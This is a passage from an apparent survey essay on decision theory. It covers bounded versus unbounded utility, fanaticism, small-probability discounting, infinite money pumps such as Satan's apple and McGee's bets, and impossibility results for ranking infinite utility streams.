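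If *u*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the number of lives saved, the agent accepts the first five redesigns and rejects the sixth. The sixth would give a 0.099 chance of saving a billion people instead of 100 million, in return for a 0.001 chance of saving one person fewer.

A ceiling also makes choices depend on events that the agent can't affect. Let *x* now be the total number of happy lives, and suppose there is a 0.9 chance that a distant galaxy contains 1,000 of them. One project would create a trillion lives here, but only if the distant galaxy is inhabited. Another has a 0.001 chance of creating 1,000 lives here, and can succeed only if that galaxy is empty. The gains in expected utility are:

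Trillion lives: 0.9 × (1 − 0.999001) ≈ 0.0009

Thousand lives: 0.001 × 0.999001 ≈ 0.001

The agent chooses the second project. If the galaxy were certainly empty and the projects had the same chances of success, the agent would prefer the first by about 0.9 to 0.001.

A ceiling on utility doesn't rule out every strange long shot either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that its past was equally good. Its citizens can either modestly benefit everyone alive or choose an option that benefits a few people only if an unlikely conspiracy theory is true and the past was in fact terrible. If the historians are right, the world is already close to the ceiling, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. An agent with bounded utility may therefore bet on the conspiracy theory.

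A defender of bounded utility can say that the ceiling represents an attitude to risk, not a limit on how good things can be. That attitude would have to be extreme. Suppose one gamble on a coin toss gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails, and another gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. An agent close enough to its ceiling at 10^10 years will choose the first. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor on utility even harder to accept than a ceiling, because extra years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

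The other complaint is that a ceiling misdescribes what some people want. A total utilitarian thinks that every additional good life adds the same amount of value, so she places no upper limit on the value of creating lives. Adopting a bounded function would mean caring about something else. Defenders can answer that her present preferences lead to the sure losses that Lin suffered, so she may not want to keep them after reflection. That gives her a reason to revise her preferences, but it doesn't show that they were bounded all along. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a personal case for bounded utility, relies on suggestive examples and admits that it has no properly satisfying argument.

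There is also a more formal argument for a ceiling. Peter Fishburn proved that Savage's axioms imply bounded utility, which Savage hadn't known when he wrote them. *The St. Petersburg Paradox* claims that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do too, because of continuity. But its argument excludes only outcomes of infinite utility, not an endless series of outcomes whose utilities are finite but grow without limit. As *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and an agent with unbounded utility can satisfy its axioms. A ceiling is necessary only if the agent must also maximise expected utility over every lottery with infinitely many outcomes.

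### Admitting fewer gambles

An agent could therefore keep unbounded utility and refuse to rank some infinite gambles. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes a version of Savage's axioms that permits this. It starts with options that have finitely many consequences, then adds infinite ones only as well-behaved limits of these. For example, a game that gives *n* units of utility if a fair coin first lands heads on toss *n* has an expected utility of 2. Savage's axioms exclude this game because its prizes have no upper limit, but the new axioms allow it.

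The new axioms also allow the St Petersburg game, giving it infinite utility, but exclude the Pasadena game. One drawback is that the St Petersburg game ties with the Petrograd game, even though the Petrograd game pays 1 more in every case. A critic objected that some people give the Pasadena game a positive probability and have preferences about it. The proposal's author replied that such games are outside the theory's scope. This is consistent, but it offers no guidance to someone who thinks she might face one.

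Scott Garrabrant, one of the researchers behind logical induction, suggested a stricter limit when discussing Christiano's proof. He doesn't advocate unbounded utility, but he thinks it is acceptable if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for every expected value to be finite. For instance, a prize of 2^*n* could have probability 3/4^*n* instead of 1/2^*n*. The prizes still have no ceiling, but the gamble's expected value is only 3. If the agent learns that the prize is at least 1,024, the expected value rises to 1,536, which is still finite. Garrabrant pointed out that the agent need not leave the permitted set of gambles when it learns something that had a positive probability or mixes finitely many such gambles.

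Nate Soares of MIRI similarly saw no reason to admit every lottery that combines infinitely many others. He suggested that a long St Petersburg game might be much less probable than its short description implies. Some people would achieve this with a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of any hypothesis on which one person's action affects an enormous number of people. Soares wasn't sure how to make such a penalty work.

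Christiano answered that, under his own beliefs, quantities such as the number of happy people already have no finite expected value. He also argued that a leverage penalty penalises the wrong hypotheses. If one person could decide the fate of an enormous number of people, an enormous number could also exist in ordinary situations, all making similar decisions. The total stakes would be just as large, even though nobody had unusual influence.

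Christiano was also dissatisfied with admitting only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. A child may later face any of infinitely many decisions, so her parents' choices about how to raise her already have infinitely many possible outcomes. He thought that someone committed to unbounded utility should instead stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty and develop another way to analyse preferences. Soares thought the point about Christiano's actual beliefs was good but wasn't fully convinced.

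The disagreement is partly about what an agent may adjust. An agent can't justify lowering an event's probability just to make its expected utility converge. If its evidence already supports probabilities that fall fast enough as utilities grow, it can keep an unbounded utility function without giving anything up. But de Blanc's theorem rules out this repair for unbounded computable utility functions when the agent assigns probabilities by a rule like Solomonoff's.

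### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another proposal keeps utility unbounded but rounds small probabilities down to zero. According to *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the Comte de Buffon argued in 1777 that people should disregard chances of 1 in 10,000 or less. His reason was that a healthy man of 56 disregards his similar chance of dying within a day, but that doesn't show that he should.

In 2014, Nicholas Smith gave a different defence of ignoring small probabilities. He argued that rationality can't require infinite precision, so for every lottery there must be some probability below which an agent may ignore an outcome. This threshold can vary between lotteries, so she needn't ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million risks. But Smith's rule only permits her to ignore small probabilities, so she can still pay a fortune for the St Petersburg game without breaking the rule.

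Bradley Monton calls ignoring very small probabilities Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. In its simplest form, the result depends on how we group outcomes. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 and has a raffle ticket with a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning a house. If "a house" is one outcome, she counts it. But if the prize could be any of 20 equally likely houses and each is a separate outcome, each has a 1-in-20,000 chance, so she ignores them all and treats the ticket as worthless. Similarly, she would ignore every possible order of a shuffled pack of cards, since each has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67.

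Beckstead and Thomas suggest tail discounting, a version that avoids this. The agent asks how likely she is to get a given outcome or a better one. If that chance is below the threshold, she uses the outcome only to break ties. She treats unusually bad outcomes the same way. The chance of getting one of the 20 houses is 1 in 1,000, so they all count, however finely she describes them.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold still causes problems. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.0000099 chance of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a 0.0000101 chance of creating one. And if value is unbounded, the agent will give up any sure payoff for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff, which seems almost as reckless as accepting a 0.00001 chance. A defender could say that the threshold is vague, just as the line between reasonable and unreasonable long shots is vague.

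To avoid recklessness without a ceiling on utility, an agent has to give sufficiently small probabilities effectively zero weight. Shrinking them is not enough. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, for example, an agent might replace each probability *p* with *p*². A one-in-a-million chance then has a weight of one in a trillion, but the agent still prefers it to a sure alternative if the prize is more than a trillion times as good.

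*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) shows that discounting small probabilities to zero violates both continuity and independence, and that either violation allows a money pump. Continuity requires, for example, that some chance of a prize worth a billion be exactly as good as a sure 1,000. But with the threshold still at 1 in 10,000, a chance of the prize is worth nothing below the threshold and at least 100,000 above it, so no chance is worth exactly 1,000.

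An agent who violates independence could lose money in the following way. She has a 1-in-4 chance of winning 1,000. If she wins, a dealer will let her swap the money for a 1-in-5,000 chance of the billion. That chance is above her threshold and worth 200,000, so she knows she will swap. But before the draw, her chance of winning and then getting the billion is 1 in 20,000, which she ignores. She therefore values her prospects at nothing while the dealer's offer is open, but would value them at 250 without it. So she pays 10 to have the dealer withdraw the offer, although she could have kept the 10 and refused the swap.

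As with earlier money pumps, the agent would be safe if she could stick to a plan. Kosonen considers several ways of avoiding exploitation and concludes that the money pump for independence makes discounting less plausible. Much of the argument also applies to other theories that violate independence, such as Buchak's.

### Ranking gambles that have no average

An agent can compare two gambles directly, without calculating an expected utility for each. Mark Colyvan proposed in 2008 finding the difference between the gambles' payoffs in each state, then averaging those differences, weighted by probability. The Petrograd game always pays 1 more than the St Petersburg game on the same coin tosses, so the average difference is 1 and Petrograd is better. If Petrograd instead pays 1 less than St Petersburg when the game ends on toss 100, the average difference is still almost 1, so Petrograd is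 still better.

This rule can't compare the Pasadena game with getting nothing, because the differences are just the Pasadena payoffs, which have no average. *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* amends Colyvan and Hájek's later version of the rule, with the aim of extending expected utility theory without changing its existing verdicts.

Easwaran's weak expectation values the Pasadena game at about 0.69 but gives no finite value to St Petersburg or Petrograd. Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne (2016) combine the two approaches by taking the weak expectation of the difference between two options' payoffs. This ranks some pairs that neither approach can rank alone. For example, it ranks Petrograd plus a separate Pasadena game above St Petersburg by about 1.69.

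Another rule ranks gambles only by stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if its chance of reaching each level of utility is at least as high as the other's, and its chance of reaching at least one level is higher. Two separate St Petersburg tickets are equally good by this standard, since their prizes have the same probabilities. Every other rule in the table leaves that pair unranked.

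| Pair | Average difference | Weak expectation | Weak expectation of the difference | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrograd and St Petersburg, same coin | Ranked | Unranked | Ranked | Ranked |
| The same, but Petrograd pays 1 less than St Petersburg on toss 100 | Ranked | Unranked | Ranked | Unranked |
| Pasadena and nothing | Unranked | Ranked | Ranked | Unranked |
| Two separate St Petersburg tickets | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Equal |
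| Leningradskij and Leningrad | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |

The games in the last row pay 2^*n* when the first heads comes on toss *n*, plus a St Petersburg ticket as a bonus for one outcome. Leningradskij gives the bonus if the first heads comes on toss 2, and Leningrad gives it if the first heads comes on toss 3, which is half as likely. Leningradskij seems clearly better, but the average difference is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Stochastic dominance doesn't rank Leningradskij higher either, because Leningrad has a higher chance of paying at least 10 (1/4 against 3/16).

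Stochastic dominance also can't settle many ordinary choices, such as a sure 1 against an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. Christian Tarsney argues in *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) that this matters less once we include an agent's uncertainty about everything else of value in the world. If that background uncertainty is large enough, many gambles with higher expected utility dominate their alternatives. Stochastic dominance still generally won't require the agent to pay Pascal's mugger.

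But this makes the agent's choice depend on things it can't affect, which was one of Beckstead and Thomas's objections to a ceiling. Jeffrey Sanford Russell has proved that if a ranking satisfies stochastic dominance, and large enough benefits far away can always make up for losses nearby, then its comparisons of what happens nearby must sometimes depend on unaffected events elsewhere. This weakens the distant-galaxy objection to bounded utility, because a version of it also applies to many unbounded theories.

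### Accepting the long shots

Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless option in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), where "fanaticism" means almost the same as Beckstead and Thomas's "recklessness". Wilkinson argues that avoiding fanaticism is worse, because it means declining attractive swaps like the devil's and letting remote events affect one's choices. It can also mean refusing to rank two options the way one already knows one would rank them after learning more.

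The last of these arguments is awkward for a fanatic, because Lin's unbounded utility made her do the same with her two tickets.

A fanatic can also try to explain away the intuition against long shots. Beckstead and Thomas note that nobody can really imagine payoffs of this size. Anyone offered such a deal would also suspect a trick or doubt her own senses. The intuition may come from those doubts rather than from a fault in the gamble as described.

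The conflict with dominance is harder to explain away, and it doesn't depend on expected utility theory. A reckless agent can start with any payoff *x*₀ and find an *x*₁ such that a 1/2 chance of *x*₁ is better than *x*₀, then an *x*₂ such that a 1/4 chance of *x*₂ is better than *x*₁, and so on. For each *n* ≥ 1, a gamble that pays each *x*ₙ with probability 1/2^*n* is at least as good as a 1/2^*n* chance of *x*ₙ and nothing otherwise, which is better than *x*ₙ₋₁. So the gamble, like Lin's ticket, is better than every one of its outcomes.

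A similar argument implies that a reckless agent prefers even a tiny chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. If a tiny chance of some finite number of years is better than a sure century, the same chance of living forever must be better too. Such an agent would take the century only if it had proof that living forever was impossible.

Even someone who only suspects that fanaticism is right may have to act fanatically. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if she handles her uncertainty about theories of value by maximising expected utility, any credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless.

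Zachary Goodsell takes these puzzles as a reason to re-examine the basic principles connecting probability and value, and argues in *Decision theory unbound* (2024) that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, proposes deciding without the formal theory when values become huge, as people did for most of history. On this view, an agent can do that without being irrational, but it still has to decide which of the devil's offers to refuse.

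## Decisions in which no option is best

An agent that receives whatever number below 1 it names has no best option. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes another example, from a 1983 paper by the philosopher John Pollock. A bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, so there is no best time for its owner to drink it.

Suppose the owner is immortal. Whatever date she picks, the wine would be better a day later, so no date is best. If she waits forever, she never tastes the wine, which is the worst result.

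### With and without a limit

How much this matters depends on whether the wine's value has a limit. Suppose the wine is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) after *n* years, and never opening it is worth 0. If the owner opens it after 999 years, she gets 0.999. Every later date is better, but by less than 0.001. She can get as close to 1 as she likes by choosing a late enough date.

If the wine is instead worth *n* after *n* years, its value has no limit for her to get close to. Whatever date she chooses, some later date would have been better by a million. *The Doubling Box* describes a faster-growing version, in which the contents of a sealed box double every day until its owner opens it. Whenever she opens it, waiting one more day would have given her twice as much.

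Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, draw the same distinction. They imagine that God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life approaches a limit, they offer the vague advice to pick a large number. If it has no limit, they think even this advice is unavailable. We can say that asking for two years is better than asking for one, and three better than two, but not which request is rational.

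*The Number Choosing Game* uses problems like this to argue that perfect theoretical rationality does not exist. The conclusion follows if a perfectly rational agent must never choose an option worse than another available one. But no agent could meet that requirement here, however well it reasoned, so the requirement seems mistaken.

### Deciding one step at a time

The wine's owner could also decide each day whether to open the bottle or wait. *Infinity in ethics*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes problems like this, with a few options at each of infinitely many times, from problems with infinitely many options at once.

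If the owner expects to open the bottle later, she should wait today. If she expects never to open it, she should open it today. But she can't consistently expect to choose well every day. If she did, she would expect waiting to turn out better than opening the bottle now, so she would wait. The same reasoning would apply every day, so she would never open it.

Arntzenius and his co-authors describe a man in Purgatory who goes wrong in a similar way. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. God repeats the offer every evening and the man always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later ones he will accept.

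Their next example, Satan's apple, is harder because it involves no such mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take any of them. If she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns utilities to the pieces and to expulsion. The first piece is half the apple and has a utility of 1/2, the second is a quarter and has a utility of 1/4, and so on. Expulsion subtracts 10.

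Taking the first piece adds 1/2 to Eve's utility whatever else she does. God expels her from the Garden only if she takes infinitely many pieces, and one piece can't change whether she does. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so taking each one increases her utility. But if she takes them all, she gets 1 − 10 = −9, while taking none would give her 0 and taking the first ten would give her 0.999.

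No single piece triggers Eve's penalty. A limit of 100 pieces wouldn't produce this puzzle, because someone who already had 100 would have a reason to refuse the next one.

Suppose Eve has to choose the whole set of pieces at once. No set is best, because every infinite set is worse than every finite one, and adding a piece improves any finite set. Each set is therefore dominated, meaning that another is certain to turn out better. If there were only finitely many sets to choose from, one would be best, and it would include every piece that is worth taking whatever else she takes, since adding a missing one would improve it. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that choosing a dominated option can be rational when every option is dominated, since otherwise no choice would be rational, so Eve may take a million pieces and stop.

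### A sure loss from favourable bets

Bets can have the same structure. In Vann McGee's 1999 example, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and a gambler may accept any of an infinite series of bets. The table shows how many dollars he wins or loses on each of the first four.

| First tails on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
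| Bet 1 | +3 | | | | 1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |

Bet 1 also loses $1 if the coin never lands tails, which has a probability of zero. Each later bet is half as likely to win as to lose, but its gain is more than twice its loss, so every bet is favourable. But each later bet's loss is $1 more than the previous bet's gain, so the gambler loses $1 whatever happens if he accepts every bet. If the first tails comes on toss 2, for example, he wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3.

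The first *n* bets together have an expected value of 2 − 1/2^*n* dollars, so accepting more of them is always better as long as he stops somewhere. The first ten are worth about $1.999, with a 1-in-1,024 chance of winning $3,069 and a 511-in-512 chance of losing $1. The value of the package approaches $2 as he adds bets, but the complete series is worth −$1.

A ceiling on utility would protect him, because the prizes would eventually stop growing fast enough to make each bet favourable. It wouldn't help Eve, whose utilities all lie between −10 and 1. Arntzenius and his co-authors also show how to produce a sure loss without anyone having unbounded utility. Bet 3 can be split among ten people, each of whom risks $1 to win $2.10. If everyone's utility rises in proportion to money for such small sums, every bet is favourable to the person who takes it, but the bettors as a group are certain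 to lose $1.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that infinite Dutch books don't show that anyone is irrational. The usual argument assumes that someone who considers each bet in a package favourable must also consider the whole package favourable. In their example, Eve can consistently think that each piece of an apple is worth taking but that the whole apple isn't.

### Riches, ruin and binding

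This defence works when an agent chooses a whole set at once. Suppose instead that Satan offers Eve the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. If she can irrevocably bind herself to a plan, such as taking only the first million pieces, she can do as well as before.

If she can't, her best choice depends on how she thinks it will affect her later ones. If her first choice would lead her to choose the same way every time, she should refuse the first piece. But if she is sure that no choice affects the others, Arntzenius and his co-authors say that she is rationally required to take every piece. Merely intending to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because the next piece will still be worth taking when Satan offers it.

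To make this easier to accept, they imagine that Eve has infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each in charge of one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he helps Eve most by taking piece 37, and every other adviser can reason in the same way. So the advisers all take their pieces and Eve is expelled, even though each of them wants what is best for her.

Binding also has to be extremely reliable. Suppose that, whatever Eve has decided, she has an independent one-in-10-million chance of taking each later piece anyway. With infinitely many pieces still to come, she will, with probability 1, take infinitely many of them. She is safe only if the chance of a lapse shrinks quickly enough, for example by halving with each piece.

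Arntzenius and his co-authors think that an Eve who can't bind herself suffers because she lacks a useful ability, not because she is irrational. Meacham objects that giving Eve the power to bind herself changes the decision problem. A theory's good advice in the new problem is no defence of its bad advice in the original. Omniscience would also help many agents, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to agents who lack it.

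He accepts that the excuse would work if no theory could do better without binding. But a theory could require Eve to choose, at each step, as she would have bound herself to choose at the start. He calls this cohesive decision theory. It has drawbacks too. For example, it implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar for the company even if she expects to drink once she is there, because the best plan is to go and not drink.

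Cohesive decision theory also permits Eve to stop without requiring her to. Since no plan is best, many plans are good enough, and whichever piece Satan offers next, some acceptable plan includes taking it. She could therefore follow the theory at every step and still take the whole apple. Meacham notes that rules requiring an agent to keep to a plan she has already made, like those of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, can oblige Eve to stop.

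Meacham's objection is convincing, but Eve can keep the Garden only by following a rule that at some point requires her to refuse a piece she would be better off taking, given everything else she will do. The rule that protected the graduate from the money pump never required the graduate to act against her preferences.

### Whether money pumps still show anything

Eve is also vulnerable to a kind of money pump. Suppose Satan charges her a tenth of what each piece is worth to her. Each piece is still worth buying, so she buys them all, and then pays him up to 9 units to take them back and let her stay. She ends up with no apple, having paid both to buy it and to return it, even though her preferences are complete and transitive.

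Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, trace such cases to what they call discontinuity at infinity. Each step in a series is an improvement, but the whole series leads to an outcome much worse than the limit the steps approach. They consider whether agents could solve the problem by binding themselves, or whether a theory of deliberation could solve it. If neither works, they conclude, money-pump arguments are invalid, because agents whose preferences have no obvious defect also end up worse off in these cases.

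Gustafsson's money pump for incomplete preferences assumes that a rational agent's series of choices can't be irrational unless one of the choices is. Eve's purchases look like a counterexample. A defender could restrict the premise to finite series, which is reasonable because the graduate faced only four offers and could reason backwards from the last one, while Eve's series has no last offer.

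The restriction wouldn't help Lin, who lost $50 over her St Petersburg ticket after only a couple of choices. Russell and Isaacs point out that Arntzenius and his co-authors can't excuse her by saying that every strategy was dominated, because staying at home wasn't. They can only say that she couldn't control her later choices, which would also excuse sure losses in finite cases.

Eve can be excused for taking a million pieces when she could have taken more, because no set of pieces is best, but that doesn't excuse taking them all, which is worse than taking any finite number. To defend taking them all, Arntzenius and his co-authors need the argument about binding, which anyone who uses finite money pumps to support expected utility theory will find hard to accept.

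### Settling without a best option

Simon's satisficers settle for a good enough option because they lack time or knowledge. The owner of a wine that keeps improving has to settle for a good enough date even if she has unlimited computing power and knows how good the wine will be on every date. Choosing a date at random doesn't help, because she would do better if every possible date were a year later.

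Meacham suggests a rule for decisions in which no option is best. If the options' expected utilities have a limit, the agent may choose any option whose expected utility is within a tiny distance of it. If they don't, the agent may choose any option with at least 10^*n* units of expected utility, for some large *n*.

The second part of the rule depends on the unit of utility, which is arbitrary. Suppose the wine is worth *n* after *n* years and the threshold is a million units, so the owner may open it after a million years. If we multiply all her utilities by 1,000 and keep the same threshold, her preferences don't change, but she may now open it after 1,000 years. When utility has an upper limit, she can avoid this problem by aiming for a share of the distance between the worst result and the limit. In the version where the wine is worth *n*/(*n* + 1), a target of 99.9% means waiting 999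 years on any scale. But her utility function doesn't determine whether she should aim for 99.9% or 99%.

Something other than her preferences must therefore determine the date. Arntzenius and his co-authors compare her situation to that of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and will go to one of them rather than starve. Unlike the ass, however, the owner will always be able to see that she could have done better.

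Limited memory can give the problem a best answer. Suppose a computer that makes no random choices must decide when to open the bottle, and can count the days only in its own memory. With 20 bits, it has 2^20 memory states, so if it changes state once a day, it must repeat one within about a million days. From then on it cycles through the same states, so if it hasn't opened the bottle yet, it never will. The best program therefore waits as long as the memory allows and then opens the bottle. With one more bit it could wait twice as long, so a designer who could choose any amount of memory would again have no best choice.

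## Comparing worlds with infinite total value

Every date for opening the EverBetter wine has a definite value, even though none is best, but an option that leads to an endless future may not have a definite value. Economists describe such a future as an infinite utility stream, which lists the value of each moment, or each generation, in order. The stream (2, 2, 2, …) is better than (1, 1, 1, …) at every moment, but both add up to infinity. Adding 5 to the first moment of either stream doesn't change its total, because infinity plus 5 is still infinity. An agent that maximises total value would be indifferent between all of these futures.

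The St Petersburg game causes trouble because its prizes grow without limit, but here every moment has a modest value, so capping the value of each moment doesn't help. The problem arises even if the agent isn't sure that the future is endless, since a 1% chance of (1, 1, 1, …) already has an infinite expected total. Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that even certainty that the future will end may not prevent the problem. If the chance that the world lasts at least *n* years is 1/*n*, it will end with probability 1, but its expected length in years is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is infinite.

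### Three substitutes for the total

The overtaking criterion ranks one stream above another if, from some moment on, the first stream's running total is always higher. A second rule compares the streams' long-run averages, which are the limits of their average values over the first *n* moments as *n* grows.

Discounting multiplies each moment's value by a weight that shrinks over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first moment has a weight of 1, the second 0.99, the third 0.99², or 0.9801, and the thousandth about 0.00004. All the weights add up to 100, so the total value is finite if every moment's value lies between a fixed minimum and maximum.

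| Stream A | Stream B | Overtaking | Long-run average | Discounting at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 forever | 1 forever | A | A (2 to 1) | A (200 to 100) |
| 3 for 100 moments, then 1 forever | 1 forever | A | Tie (1 each) | A (227 to 100) |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | Unranked | Tie (0.5 each) | A (50.3 to 49.7) |
| 0 for 1,000 moments, then 2 forever | 1 forever | A | A (2 to 1) | B (0.009 to 100) |

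The overtaking criterion can't rank the third pair because A's running total keeps moving ahead and B's keeps catching up. A's totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, … and B's are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …. The criterion also treats some delays as losses. Delaying (1, 2, 3, …) by one moment gives (0, 1, 2, …), and so does subtracting 1 from every moment. Any rule that counts the subtraction as a loss must therefore count the delay as one too.

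The long-run average is unaffected by anything that happens in a finite period, even a trillion years of misery. It also gives an agent no reason to start a useful project today rather than later, since every start date leads to the same average, although never starting is worse. Some streams have no long-run average. In a stream of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the running average keeps swinging between about ⅓ and ⅔.

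Discounting ranks all four pairs but gives the distant future almost no weight. A benefit of 1 at every moment from the 1,001st onwards is worth about 0.004 in total, so the agent would prefer a single benefit of 0.01 at the first moment.

### Discounting and what the agent wants

Philosophers have long objected to preferring one generation to another. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) quotes Henry Sidgwick's view that the time at which someone lives can't affect the value of his happiness. Frank Ramsey thought this preference came "merely from the weakness of the imagination".

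Ord objects that economists often adopt discounting to solve a technical problem with infinity, and that it then changes their choices in finite cases too. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent chooses 1 unit now over 20,000 units at the thousandth moment, even if it knows that the world will end soon afterwards. Discounting correctly describes the desires of an agent that really is this impatient, but if the agent would rather have the 20,000 units, discounting replaces its desires with others that are easier to add up.

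An agent can also have reasons to discount that don't involve impatience. If the world has a 1% chance of ending after each moment, an agent that cares equally about all moments will still multiply the value of each successive moment by another factor of 0.99, the probability of reaching it from the one before. This gives (1, 1, 1, …) an expected total of 100. But the expected total is infinite again if the agent is unsure of the risk and thinks every constant risk between 0 and 1% is equally likely.

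Money may also be worth less to future people because they will be richer. *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* separates this reason for discounting from pure time preference, which gives utility itself less weight because it comes later. It argues that the rate of pure time preference could plausibly be zero, even if people discount goods.

The axioms used to defend discounting don't show that someone who cares equally about all moments should discount. Theorems that go back to the economist Tjalling Koopmans's work in 1960 derive discounting from conditions such as continuity, which here means that tiny changes at every moment can't make the ranking jump. The overtaking criterion violates continuity. It ranks a gain of 0.001 at every moment above a single gain of 1,000, and would do so for any smaller positive gain, but the ranking reverses if the repeated gain is zero.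 Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that continuity rules out any complete and transitive ranking that treats moments impartially and counts every improvement. Someone who cares equally about all moments therefore has a reason to reject continuity.

### Why no number can represent impartial concern

According to *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, a survey of the field, most impossibility results come from a conflict between two conditions.

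- Sensitivity, which economists call the Pareto principle: if one stream is at least as good at every moment and better at some moment, it is better.
- Impartiality: swapping the values of two moments makes a stream neither better nor worse.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no utility function on infinite streams satisfies both conditions, even if every moment is worth either 0 or 1.

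1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order. For each real number *r* between 0 and 1, let *S*(*r*) be the stream that has a 1 at moment *n* if the *n*th fraction is below *r*, and a 0 otherwise.
2. Change one of the 0s in *S*(*r*) to a 1. By sensitivity, the new stream has a higher utility, so there is a gap between the two utilities.
3. If *s* is larger than *r*, then *S*(*s*) has all the 1s in *S*(*r*) and infinitely many more. By impartiality, we can move the 1 that we added in step 2 to one of those extra moments without changing the utility. *S*(*s*) is still better, so the gap for *s* lies entirely above the gap for *r*.
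4. Every real number *r* therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as real numbers. Georg Cantor proved that there aren't.

Without a utility function, an agent can't calculate the expected utility of an option that might lead to any of several endless futures. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *On infinite ethics* replied that, by theorems like Savage's, any agent that meets the axioms already has a utility function that assigns ordinary numbers to infinite worlds. That is correct, but Basu and Mitra's theorem implies that such an agent must favour some moments over others or ignore some improvements.

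Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) proved in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that numbers cannot represent the overtaking criterion either. An impartial function may exist if we weaken the sensitivity requirement. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) reports that requiring sensitivity only to improvements at infinitely many moments is still too strong. But if each moment's value comes from a finite set, Petri's 2019 formula is impartial and sensitive to any improvement that affects more than a vanishing share of moments in the long run. Work on such conditions continues, for example in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026).

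### Rankings that nobody can write down

An agent might settle for ranking all worlds without assigning them numbers. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete, transitive ranking can satisfy both sensitivity and impartiality. He started with the partial ranking that these conditions imply, which leaves (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) unranked, and used a theorem that extends any such partial ranking to a complete one. The theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume infinitely many arbitrary choices without giving a rule for making them.

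Zame showed that Svensson had to rely on an axiom of this kind. The weaker axiom of dependent choice is enough for nearly all of economics, but it isn't enough to prove that such a ranking exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove that it meets the conditions. Luc Lauwers independently reached a similar result by a different method. So although these rankings exist, a designer couldn't program an agent to use one.

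Zame also claimed that under any impartial ranking, almost all pairs of streams have neither stream strictly above the other. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction to his paper by Greinecker and Nielsen, showed that this is false. They modified Svensson's argument slightly to obtain an impartial and sensitive ranking that strictly ranks almost every pair. The same theorem appears in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025). These rankings therefore need not leave many ties, but the error doesn't affect Zame's other theorems, so the problem remains that nobody can describe them.

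These theorems concern all possible streams, but a bounded agent can describe only some of them. If it considers only streams that eventually repeat a fixed pattern, it can rank them by their long-run averages and break ties by the average lead in the running total. For example, the running total of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is ahead of that of (0, 1, 0, 1, …) by 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which averages ½, so the first stream is better by ½. This rule is complete, impartial, sensitive and easy to compute. But it gives the long-run average absolute priority, so the agent would accept any finite loss in return for a permanent improvement, however slight.

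### Using infinite numbers

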